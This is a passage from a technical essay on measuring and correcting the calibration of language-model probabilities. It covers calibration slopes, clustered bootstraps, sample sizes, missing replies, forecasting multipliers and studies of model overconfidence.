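Regressing a claim's truth on the model's stated probability suits software that acts on that probability. The intercept also shows whether the model says "yes" too readily. Regressing the correctness of the model's verdicts can obscure this bias because it combines "yes" and "no" verdicts. For open questions with no fixed pair of answers, correctness is often the only available outcome. A published slope is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome the regression used.

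### Repeated and related judgments

Asking a model 40 questions five times each yields 200 rows of data but far fewer than 200 independent judgments. If the outcome is whether a claim is true, it is the same in all five runs, and the stated probabilities are usually similar. Ordinary logistic regression calculates its standard errors as if all 200 rows were independent.

For a rough correction, let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same question in what they contribute to the estimate of the slope. With m runs per question, the variance of the slope grows by a factor of

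1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five runs and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 4.2, so the correct standard error is about 2.05 times the one the software reports. The 200 rows carry about as much information as 48 independent questions. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same questions would raise that total only to 50, so an analyst making 200 calls to the model learns much more by using 200 different questions.

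The cluster bootstrap accounts for this dependence in the interval without a formula. The analyst draws 40 questions at random from the original 40, with replacement, and keeps all five runs of each question drawn. They refit the regression, record the slope and repeat the process a thousand times or more. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the slopes form a 95% interval. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used this method for a model that scored several answers to each of 5,000 prompts, resampling whole prompts 1,000 times. The method suited the data because 74% of the variation in the scores was between prompts.

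The clusters must be large enough that observations that depend on each other fall in the same one. Le estimated that the slope for large political trades was 0.53 higher than for single-contract trades. Resampling individual trades gave an interval from 0.29 to 0.75. The interval widened to 0.14 to 1.32 when whole contracts were resampled, and to 0.12 to 1.80 when events, each of which can have several related contracts, were resampled. Standard errors for slopes were around 50 times as large when clustered by event as when trades were treated as independent. For claims taken from documents, the equivalent of an event is the document, or a group of documents about the same incident.

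A mixed model instead gives each question or document its own random shift:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b · logit(p) + u

where u varies from one cluster to the next with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation that the software estimates. The coefficient b now describes claims within clusters that share the same u, and it is usually further from 0 than the slope across all claims. If the standard deviation of u is 1.5, a slope of 0.67 within clusters corresponds to roughly 0.5 overall. Calibration concerns frequencies across all claims, so the overall figure is the one to report. Mixed models also work poorly for repeated runs of one claim, because the outcome never varies within a cluster and the estimated shifts tend to become enormous. They are better suited to documents that each supply a mixture of true and false claims.

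Averaging the five runs and fitting the regression to the resulting 40 rows gives a valid slope for the averaged forecast, but not for a single reply. Random variation between runs pulls the slope for single replies toward 0, and averaging removes some of that variation.

### How many claims are enough

The required number depends heavily on how widely the stated probabilities are spread. To get a 95% interval that extends 0.1 on either side of the slope, an analyst needs about 880 independent claims if a calibrated model states 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, and about 9,700 if it states only 0.6 and 0.4. The second number is larger because 0.6 and 0.4 are so close in log-odds that small errors in the observed frequencies change the slope a great deal. If the judgments are dependent, the analyst must multiply either number by the factor above.

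Published guidance on sample size mostly concerns clinical models. Van Calster and colleagues set a minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a flexible calibration curve. This is a reasonable starting point for a set of claims, but it does not guarantee a precise slope. Le required at least 200 trades for each slope, but many trades can come from one contract, so 200 trades may cover far fewer independent outcomes.

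In Ebrahim's simulations, the Cox test detected a problem in about 40% of cases when predicted risks were on average one percentage point away from the smoothed curve of true risks, and in about 98% when they were five points away. These rates combine test sets of several sizes, so they may not hold for any particular size. But the test can miss a moderate error, so a non-significant result is not proof of calibration.

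Correcting the probabilities also takes data. Ebrahim's logistic recalibration, which fits two coefficients, made the probabilities worse when fitted on 100 patients. When fitted on 500, it did little harm to models trained on 500 patients and helped models that were poorly calibrated. Isotonic regression did worse than logistic recalibration at both sizes.

### Rounding and missing answers

Language models tend to write round numbers. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values, so two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. These scores rated quality rather than probability, but a model that states probabilities in multiples of 5% can use only 21 values.

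Rounding matters most near the ends of the scale. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, a stated 50% covers everything from 47.5% to 52.5%, a range of 0.2 in log-odds. A stated 95% covers 92.5% to 97.5%, a range of 1.15, and a stated 100% covers everything above 97.5%, which has no upper limit in log-odds. The analyst doesn't need to guess the unrounded numbers, since people and software act on the rounded ones and the slope should describe those. But the analyst should check how many claims were given each value. If most were given 95% or 5%, those two values largely determine the slope, and the slope is weak evidence about the rest of the scale.

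Averaging several runs produces finer values. In a test with 500 prompts, Landesberg found that two or more answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts when the model scored each answer once, and on 29% when he averaged five scores per answer. The averaged number needs its own slope estimate, as explained above.

Missing answers are a more serious problem because they are rarely a random sample. In Kim and Kang's study, the model with the lowest rate of usable replies, 90%, often reached the length limit in long answers before it gave a probability. When they changed the scale to 0 to 100, they could use only 26% of the replies from Llama-3-8B, which often left out the required label, but at least 99% of those from every other model. Wang and colleagues had some models refuse to judge the emotion in certain sentences, so they sent the prompts again, sometimes slightly reworded, and left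 out the cases that still failed.

An accident in the claim-verification study shows how missing answers can inflate a model's score. Do Rosario and Atef first ran GPT-6 Astra with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. The model's internal reasoning sometimes used up the limit, so 84 of the 495 claims received no answer. When they repeated the run with the same prompt and a higher limit, Astra scored 77.55 on the 411 claims it had answered the first time and 73.06 on the full set, so the missing claims were evidently harder. The score is the mean of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims, averaged over 11 datasets.

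Missing replies can distort the slope in the same way. The earlier model states 0.9 for 100 claims and 0.1 for another 100, and is right about 75 in each group, which gives a slope of 0.5. Suppose replies are missing for 20 claims in each group, and the model would have been right about only 10 of those 20. Then 65 of the remaining 80 judgments in each group are correct, and the slope rises to 0.67 although the model has not improved.

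Under do Rosario and Atef's rule, a failed answer counts as wrong, so that a system can't raise its accuracy by declining hard cases. There is no equivalent rule for a slope, because a missing reply has no stated probability. The analyst can report how many replies are missing, compare the share missing across subjects and between true and false claims, and rerun failures caused by a technical limit. Assigning 0.5 to the replies still missing shows what would happen if software treated every refusal as "don't know", but the analyst should state that assumption.

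### Domains with different slopes

A single slope fitted to several kinds of claims may not fit any of them. Suppose a model states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 equally often in each of two subjects with the same number of claims. The slope is 0.5 in the first subject and 1.5 in the second, so 75% of the claims given 0.9 are true in the first and 96% in the second. Across both subjects, 86% of the claims given 0.9 are true, and the pooled slope is 0.82. Correcting every 0.9 to 0.86 would leave those probabilities 11 points too high in the first subject and 11 points too low in the second.

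Le found a pooled slope of 0.93 for political contracts one to three hours before they closed, which suggests that prices were slightly too extreme. But the slope was 1.08 for contracts about the Trump administration, which made up 63% of the trades, and 1.81 for those about the Electoral College. Smaller groups, including contracts about the Biden administration with a slope of −0.14, pulled the pooled slope below 1.

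One remedy is to fit a separate slope for each subject, but small groups give noisy estimates, and some will look unusual by chance. Le's hierarchical model addresses this by pulling each estimate toward the general pattern, more strongly when its standard error is large. The slope for political markets exceeded the average by 0.156 before this adjustment and by 0.107 after it. About half of the variation among Le's 216 slopes was estimation noise.

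### Inspecting the curve

A reliability diagram shows whether one slope is a fair summary, and it doesn't require clipping the stated probabilities. Jev's diagram is lopsided. Among claims that Jev gave an average probability of 0.05, 29% were supported. From 0.64 upward, claims were supported about as often as stated or somewhat less, and the shortfall was clear only between 0.92 and 0.98. Do Rosario and Atef described the low end as under-confident, meaning that the stated probability of support was too low. For the slope, those probabilities are too extreme, because a stated 0.05 amounts to 95% confidence that the claim is unsupported.

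The diagram depends on how the claims are binned. Jev's probabilities pile up at 0 and 1, so bins of equal width would leave most of the middle bins empty. Do Rosario and Atef used ten bins with equal numbers of claims, which split the 86 zeros between two bins. The ECE was 0.099 with ten bins and 0.107 with fifteen. The Brier score, which needs no bins, was 0.153.

Jev's probabilities ranked supported claims above unsupported ones well (AUROC 0.868). Jev's confidence was less good at ranking its correct verdicts above its mistakes (AUROC 0.722), so escalating its least confident claims to GPT-6 Astra gave no better accuracy than escalating the same share at random.

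### How the elicitation route changes the result

Landesberg compared written and token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. In one version, the judging model wrote the probability that answer A was better. In the other, it replied with only "A" or "B", and he calculated the probability from the tokens. He sorted each set of probabilities into five bins and, in each bin, measured the gap between the average probability and the share of pairs in which A was in fact better. The mean gap was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities.

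This average gives every bin the same weight, regardless of size. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the gaps in those two bins were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by size would probably make the token method look worse. In the top bin, the average token probability was 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of pairs. A line through only the outermost bins would have a slope of about 0.17 for token probabilities and 0.88 for written ones. The written probabilities were also inaccurate in the middle, where A was better in only 46% of pairs with an average probability of 0.69.

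Kim and Kang's results are a reason not to conclude that written probabilities are always better. They tested each of five open models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, on each of four sets of questions. The models wrote a short answer to each question and a probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then measured the token probability of that same answer after different preceding texts, keeping its written probability and mark fixed.

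The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt, so the same answers could make a model look too cautious or too confident. The ranking of answers also changed, with the AUROC of the token probabilities rising from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the written probabilities.

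Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. The ECEs of the written and token probabilities differed by an average of 0.304 after the bare question, and the switch changed that difference by an average of 0.287. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. Adding a request for a short guess changed the difference by 0.175, even though the request did not mention confidence, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed it by only 0.031. The shift also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

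Written probabilities also depended on how the answer was worded. When researchers supplied a correct answer, the models gave its standard form a probability 0.114 higher on average than another accepted name for the same thing. They gave the standard form only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model.

Kim and Kang measured ECE and AUROC rather than the slope, but they also corrected token probabilities with Platt scaling, which estimates an intercept and a slope. They fitted the correction in one context, either the original prompt or the bare question, and applied it to the same answers in the other. In all 20 combinations, and in both directions, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted in the right context. It was higher by an average of 0.128 when they applied the original prompt's correction to the bare question, and by 0.049 the other way round. An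 analyst who rewrites a prompt therefore needs to estimate the slope again, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

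## Slopes measured in language models

Language models state probabilities that are too cautious in some studies and too extreme in others. Much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers often test a correction instead of reporting a calibration slope. If multiplying the log-odds of forecasts by a number above 1 makes the forecasts more accurate, they were probably too close to 0.5, which corresponds to a slope above 1.

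### Forecasts that hedge toward 0.5

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models hedge when they forecast. In its system, OpenAI's o3 model researches each yes-or-no question ten times, with separate news searches each time. A supervisor model then searches again to settle disagreements among the ten forecasts, and a final step multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3, or about 1.73.

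They illustrate the problem with an event that has a true probability of 0.85 but gets a forecast of 0.6. Hedging that strong would mean a slope of 4.3, and correcting by √3 would raise the forecast only to 0.67.

Alur and colleagues also print two of o3's explanations. Asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, the model estimated that the record had a chance above 99% of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The second example is weaker evidence of hedging. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, close to its estimate of the historical rate, about 61%. The index did rise, but a forecast so close to the base rate was reasonable. Alur and colleagues suspect that hedging comes from training on human feedback, and found that changing the prompt did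 little to reduce it.

Their accuracy results are more informative. They compared corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (mean of ten forecasts) | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted on an older benchmark | 0.1104 |
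| Isotonic regression fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on an older benchmark | 0.1134 |

The value √3 comes from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden. Alur and colleagues adopted it to avoid tuning the multiplier to the benchmark. The Brier score fell by 0.0064, or nearly 6%, with the multiplier, but some of that gain may come from the supervisor. The complete system, which includes the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, and the supervisor alone scored 0.1125 in a separate test. If the corrected score in the table includes the supervisor's effect, the multiplier contributed about 0.0049.

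This system would have scored best with a multiplier of 2.27, which changes a stated 0.7 to 0.87. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, which are far enough from 0.5 to show a clear direction but far enough from 0 and 1 to be moved substantially.

Alur and colleagues then applied the same correction to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The best multiplier for their median forecasts was 1.72. Both sets of forecasts combined several separate judgments, which tends to pull the result toward 0.5. This is a more likely common cause of the hedging than training on human feedback, which cannot explain hedging in people.

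### The same multiplier on GPT-5.1

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) later tested √3 on another forecaster, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a web search tool. This time the multiplier made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026.

The correction may have done more harm than a comparison with the baseline of 0.1517 implies. That baseline is the score for single forecasts, but the paper describes the correction's input in one place as the original forecast and in another as an "ensemble mean". The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417, so if Yuan and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of that mean, the correction did five times as much harm.

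Random variation is a plausible explanation if they multiplied single forecasts, because a multiplier above 1 stretches the random part of a forecast along with the informative part. They also asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that each event would not happen. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the typical gap (the root mean square) was about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared gap by 76%, while multiplying by √3 increased it by 61%. The system in the earlier study combined ten forecasts before applying √3.

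The two studies also differ in their models, search tools, questions and prompts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of averaging. The prompt for GPT-5.1 described it as a well-calibrated forecaster and warned that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. Lowering every probability by the same proportion improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.1498. This suggests that some of the error came from probabilities that were too high overall, which a multiplier on the log-odds is not designed to correct.

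By contrast, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that language models' stated forecasts are often overconfident, citing three studies from 2024 and 2025.

### How much hedging the multiplier needs

The √3 correction overshoots when a model's forecasts are only mildly hedged, and can make them worse. Its failure on GPT-5.1 therefore does not show that the model's forecasts were too extreme.

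If a model gives probability p to events that happen with frequency q, its expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A correction changes only the first term, so it helps when q is closer to the corrected probability than to the original. The break-even frequency is halfway between the two. The last column of the table gives the slope that corresponds to that frequency when the intercept is 0.

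| Stated probability | After multiplying by √3 | Break-even frequency | Break-even slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.25 |

If a model's slope is 1.2, its forecasts are too cautious. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.2 would improve them, but multiplying by √3 makes them less accurate than the original forecasts. A worse Brier score after the √3 correction is therefore compatible with a slope below 1, exactly 1, or somewhat above 1. An analyst has to fit the slope to determine which is true.

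The mix of questions matters too. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, lists how often past ForecastBench questions of each type resolved yes. The rate was 99% for questions about whether a swimming world record would stand and 58% for questions about whether a share price would rise. None of the forecasting methods Murphy compared did better than chance on the share-price questions.

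Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to swimming questions and 0.7 to share-price questions, and the events happen at those rates. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises 0.97 to 0.998, which improves the expected Brier score by about 0.0003, and raises 0.7 to 0.81, which worsens the score by about 0.04. One such share-price question cancels the gain on more than a hundred swimming questions. Hedging on near-certain events, as in the Cielo example, barely affects the Brier score, though it matters more under the log loss or to anyone who bets on rare events.

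### One slope with an offset for each source

Murphy's own forecasting system addresses the differences between sources with a correction that is partly shared:

corrected p = σ(a · logit(p) + b + δₛ)

The slope a and intercept b are the same for all questions, while δₛ is an offset for source s, such as the prediction market Polymarket. The fit minimises the log loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared offsets, with λ = 1. The penalty keeps an offset near 0 unless there is enough evidence from that source to move it.

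This is partial pooling, a compromise between one correction for all sources and a separate correction for each. In a constructed example, a is 1, b is 0, and a model gives a probability of 0.5 to every question from two sources. In the first source, 7 of 10 questions come true, and in the second, 140 of 200 do. Complete pooling would leave the probabilities for both sources at 0.5 if the shared coefficients stayed fixed. Separate corrections would raise both to 0.7, although 7 out of 10 could easily be luck. With the penalty added to the total log loss, partial pooling raises the first source's probabilities to 0.61 and the second's to 0.69.

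Le's model for prediction markets uses the same principle but pools the slopes, whereas Murphy's offsets change only the level. Murphy justifies the offsets by observing that the language model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of statistical series. An offset can correct probabilities that are too high on one source and too low on another. But if the probabilities are too spread out on one source and too close together on the other, the sources need different slopes, because a shared value of a stretches both or shrinks both.

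The DBnomics half of this comparison may also provide little evidence about language models. In the configuration Murphy used for the main comparison, a nearest-neighbour program estimated those probabilities from past values, without the language model. Murphy chose this arrangement because the model did poorly on seasonal data such as temperatures. The offset for DBnomics would then correct the program's errors.

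The measured benefits were small. Murphy reports them on the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 0.72 points with market prices in the prompt and by 1.48 without them. The version with offsets raised it by 0.98 and 1.80. Alur and colleagues' improvement in Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 equals 0.96 points on this index. Murphy attributes the smaller gains with market prices to the information the prices already contain, which leaves less to correct.

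Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from either correction for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 questions from October and November 2025. The test somewhat favored the corrections, because each was fitted on all the other forecasts in the set, which could include the same question with a different deadline. Separately, Murphy tried pulling forecasts toward 0.5 when repeated runs disagreed. Cross-validation selected no pull, which is mild evidence against over-extreme forecasts. The rule could not have shown that forecasts were too moderate, because it could only move them toward 0.5.

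The software around a model can move its forecasts toward 0.5. Murphy's system limits submitted probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, so it can never match a 99% base rate. It also records 0.5 for a failed run. If four runs return 0.95 and a fifth fails, their arithmetic mean is 0.86, and averaging the log-odds gives 0.91. An analyst who fitted a slope to the combined forecasts might attribute the shift from failed runs to the model, even though fixing those runs would remove it.

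### Risk estimates in intensive care

In medicine, small samples can make it hard to tell the direction of the error. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, studied patients at a hospital in Antalya, Türkiye, who had bled from a burst aneurysm in the brain. Some of these patients develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which brain function worsens or new tissue damage appears, typically 3 to 14 days after the bleed.

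In May 2026, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking each patient's records and asked for the probability of this complication as a whole number from 0 to 100. They did this three times per patient, each time in a new chat, first with data from day 1, then adding day 3, then day 5. A panel that did not see the predictions determined that 60 of the 216 patients had the complication. It could not classify 15 others, which left 201 for the main analysis.

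About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong. The model gave its confidence as a separate number from the risk, so this error rate does not show whether its risk estimates were too extreme. The model gave false reassurance less often than two intensive care specialists did. Ay and colleagues attribute this to a more cautious threshold, which here means that the model flagged risks more readily, not that its estimates were closer to 50%.

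A slope estimated from a study of this size would be imprecise. For a calibrated model with an AUROC in the study's range of 0.703 to 0.747, 201 patients and 60 events give the slope a standard error of roughly 0.2, so a 95% interval extends about 0.4 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.8, for example, would be compatible with both marked overextremity and mild hedging.

The AUROC was higher in the last phase than in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The prediction task was also somewhat different in the later phases, because the complication could begin on day 3 and some patients' records may already have shown signs of it by day 5. When Ay and colleagues accounted for the date of onset, the apparent improvement in discrimination shrank.

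The study left out patients who died or moved to another hospital before day 5, because the third prediction would have been impossible. A doctor using the model on day 1 doesn't know which patients will still be there on day 5. The calibration slope for everyone admitted could therefore differ from the slope for those who stayed, especially if the excluded patients were sicker.

Correcting the model's probabilities with a slope estimated from so few patients would be risky. If the estimated slope were 0.8 and the intercept 0, a stated probability of 0.8 would be corrected to 0.75. A slope 0.4 lower would give 0.64, and a slope 0.4 higher would give 0.84. As in Ebrahim's simulations, a correction fitted to a small sample can add more error than it removes.

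### What a fixed correction assumes

Multiplying log-odds by a constant leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the adjusted forecasts can be accurate only if events given 0.5 happen half the time. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to events that happen only 45% of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises the forecast to 0.67, further from the truth, even if the model's slope is well above 1. Fitting an intercept along with the slope avoids this problem, provided there are enough outcomes to estimate both.

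A constant multiplier also assumes that the slope found in one setting holds in the next. Alur and colleagues found that corrections transferred only partly between benchmarks. Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0069 when they fitted it on the benchmark being tested, but by 0.0036 when they fitted it on an older one. The gain from isotonic regression fell further, from 0.0043 to 0.0006. Its flexible curve can follow details of the fitting data that do not recur elsewhere.

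A new prompt can undo a correction even if the questions stay the same, as Kim and Kang found with token probabilities. Reducing a forecasting system from ten runs to one could have the same effect. Single forecasts contain more random variation than the average of ten, so a multiplier chosen for the average is likely to be too large for them.

A fitted slope corrects every forecast of 0.7 by the same amount, whether the forecast rests on a careful search or an outdated article. Yuan and colleagues tested how much more information improves a correction. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning on each question and on several related ones. The Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375. With only the questions and numerical forecasts, it fell to 0.1476, so most of the improvement depended on the reasoning. Replacing the related questions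 with repeated runs of the same question made little difference, giving a score of 0.1382.

Dai and colleagues use a calibrator that needs less compute, a model with one billion parameters that reads the question and the original forecast but not the reasoning. It returns a probability and a measure of how uncertain that probability is. They trained it on outcomes and on the forecasts of people on Metaculus and Polymarket, including how much those forecasts varied. Because the calibrator reads the question, it can raise one forecast of 0.7 and lower another, which a single slope cannot do.

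Their test also resembles practical use more closely than a random split of old questions would, because the calibrator was trained on questions with outcomes before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 questions with outcomes between August 2025 and January 2026. It generally produced more accurate and better-calibrated forecasts than standard corrections such as Platt scaling. It also improved forecasts on questions from Kalshi, an exchange that supplied none of the training data.

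## What overconfidence means for a model's judgments

People who call a language model overconfident can mean four things. The model's average confidence in its chosen answers may exceed the share that are right. Its probabilities may be too extreme, which gives a calibration slope below 1. It may overpredict an event, such as "the document supports this claim". Or it may make too many mistakes at very high confidence, whatever its average confidence.

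The same set of judgments can give a different result on each measure. In a constructed example, a model gives 100 claims a probability of 0.99, and 93 of them are true. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.4, and 20 of them are true. Its verdict is "true" with a confidence of 0.99 for each claim in the first group, and "false" with a confidence of 0.6 for each claim in the second.

| Meaning | Measure | Result |
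|---|---|---|
| Confidence exceeds accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.795 − 0.865 = −0.07 |
| Probabilities are over-extreme | Calibration slope | 0.79 |
| Event is overpredicted | Mean stated probability minus share of true claims | 0.695 − 0.565 = +0.13 |
| Errors at very high confidence | Wrong verdicts at 99% confidence | 7 in 100, where 1 is expected |

The model is underconfident by seven points on the first measure and has a problem on the other three. Its "false" verdicts are right 80% of the time, but its confidence in them is only 60%. On average, this underconfidence outweighs the overconfidence at 99%. Raising the model's confidence would bring the average closer to its accuracy but would not fix the seven errors at 99%. Those errors matter most if software acts without review on any verdict with confidence above 95%.

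### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you are better than you are, overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others, and overprecision is excessive certainty that you know the truth. Don Moore and Paul Healy drew this distinction in 2008, and Michael and colleagues use it in their study of eleven models, which supplies much of the evidence below.

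Asking "How sure are you that this answer is correct?" cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too certain of an answer means overrating your chance of being right. Michael and colleagues suggest asking people what score they expect on a whole test and, separately, how certain they are of that estimate. For example, a student who is convinced she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score but is overprecise about it.

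Overplacement requires an opponent or a comparison group. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models and, after each of three speeches, privately asked each side for its chance of winning. Every debate has one winner, so the average estimate should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last ones. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also said that their chance was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

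In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is too strong for any single debate, because the two sides had different information. Each model stated its confidence after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. That difference could justify the numbers in some individual debates, but not an average confidence of 83%.

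*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) has a model answer as an expert, a layman or a random person and compares each persona's miscalibration with the model's own. Because the same model plays every persona, this measures how it portrays other people, not how it ranks against them.

### Confidence minus accuracy in eleven models

The usual measure for language models is the simplest of the four, mean confidence minus accuracy. Michael and colleagues used it in a preregistered study of eleven models, all now more than a year old. Five were marketed as reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and six were chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Overall, the models reported a mean confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The table shows the eleven models' average results on each set of questions.

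| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
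| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If each set counts equally, average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 73%, a gap of seven points instead of nine.

The HaluEval row measures something different, because the models stated the probability that a supplied answer was correct instead of choosing an answer themselves. "Accuracy" here is the share of supplied answers that were correct. A model that gave a false answer a probability of 0.1 did well, but the calculation treats this as low confidence rather than as high confidence that the answer was false. The 17-point difference therefore means that the models, on average, overestimated the probability that a supplied answer was correct.

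An average over models can hide large differences between them. On the logic puzzles, four models solved 95% to 97% with an average confidence of 94%, so they were slightly underconfident. The other seven solved 29% to 45% with an average confidence of 78%, so they were overconfident by 41 points. Average overconfidence across all eleven was 25 points, which describes neither group. The sample was also small, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 puzzles.

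### LifeEval, where the true probability is known

Trivia and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty within one kind of question. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and outputs the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

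Nobody needs to wait for the person to die. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the chance of dying at each age, and the true probability for a guess k and a radius r is

p = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i, given the age already reached, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age. If a model guesses 78 for a man of 25 with a radius of five years, the correct confidence is his chance of dying between 73 and 83.

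The models' guesses were good, with an average 53% chance of being within the radius, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses. Most of the error was in the models' confidence. At a radius of one year, they stated a 34.2% chance of being within it, when the true chance was 9.6%. At 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true chance was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues then regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which they define as 1 minus the probability of the best possible guess. Because the models' guesses were close to the best ones, accuracy fell by roughly one point for each point of difficulty. A coefficient of 1 therefore means confidence did not change with difficulty, and a coefficient of 0 means it fell as fast as accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996. The average was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

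Some reasoning models may have recalled the tables instead of estimating. An automated judge found clear signs that specific table values had been recalled in 71% to 72% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. When Michael and colleagues kept only answers without such signs, the relationship between difficulty and overconfidence remained, but o3's coefficient rose from 0.19 to 0.41, based on only 36 answers. Recall cannot explain all of the reasoning models' advantage, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed clear signs of it in only one of 751 answers and had a coefficient of 0.18.

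### The hard-easy effect

In the 1970s, psychologists found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Difficulty changes accuracy directly, but it changes confidence only as far as the person or model notices it. Random error in reported confidence can produce the same pattern.

In a constructed example, a model's confidence moves half as fast as its accuracy:

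confidence = 0.45 + 0.5 × accuracy

On questions the model gets right half the time, it states an average confidence of 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 points. On questions it gets right 90% of the time, its average confidence matches its accuracy. On questions it always gets right, it states an average of 95%, so it is underconfident by five points. Anyone who assembles a test can therefore make this model look overconfident, calibrated or underconfident by choosing the questions.

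The effect also distorts comparisons between models. The same questions are easier for a stronger model, so it may show less overconfidence even if both models' confidence follows the same formula. A fairer comparison matches the models on accuracy, or plots overconfidence against accuracy over several levels of difficulty.

Michael and colleagues describe the hard-easy effect in AI confidence as a new finding, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar result for larger models and overconfidence throughout for smaller ones. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives evidence from a graduate economics exam that models are poor at noticing difficulty. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked their own success rate.

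Difficulty does not fully explain models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on reasoning problems and found that all of them overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%. People with about the same accuracy as the more advanced models were far less overconfident. The difference in overconfidence between people and models was small when they were certain of their answers and grew sharply when they were less sure.

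### Forecasting success on open conjectures

Overconfidence should be very large on very hard tasks, and it was in a study of research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. On 12 August 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success. It then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

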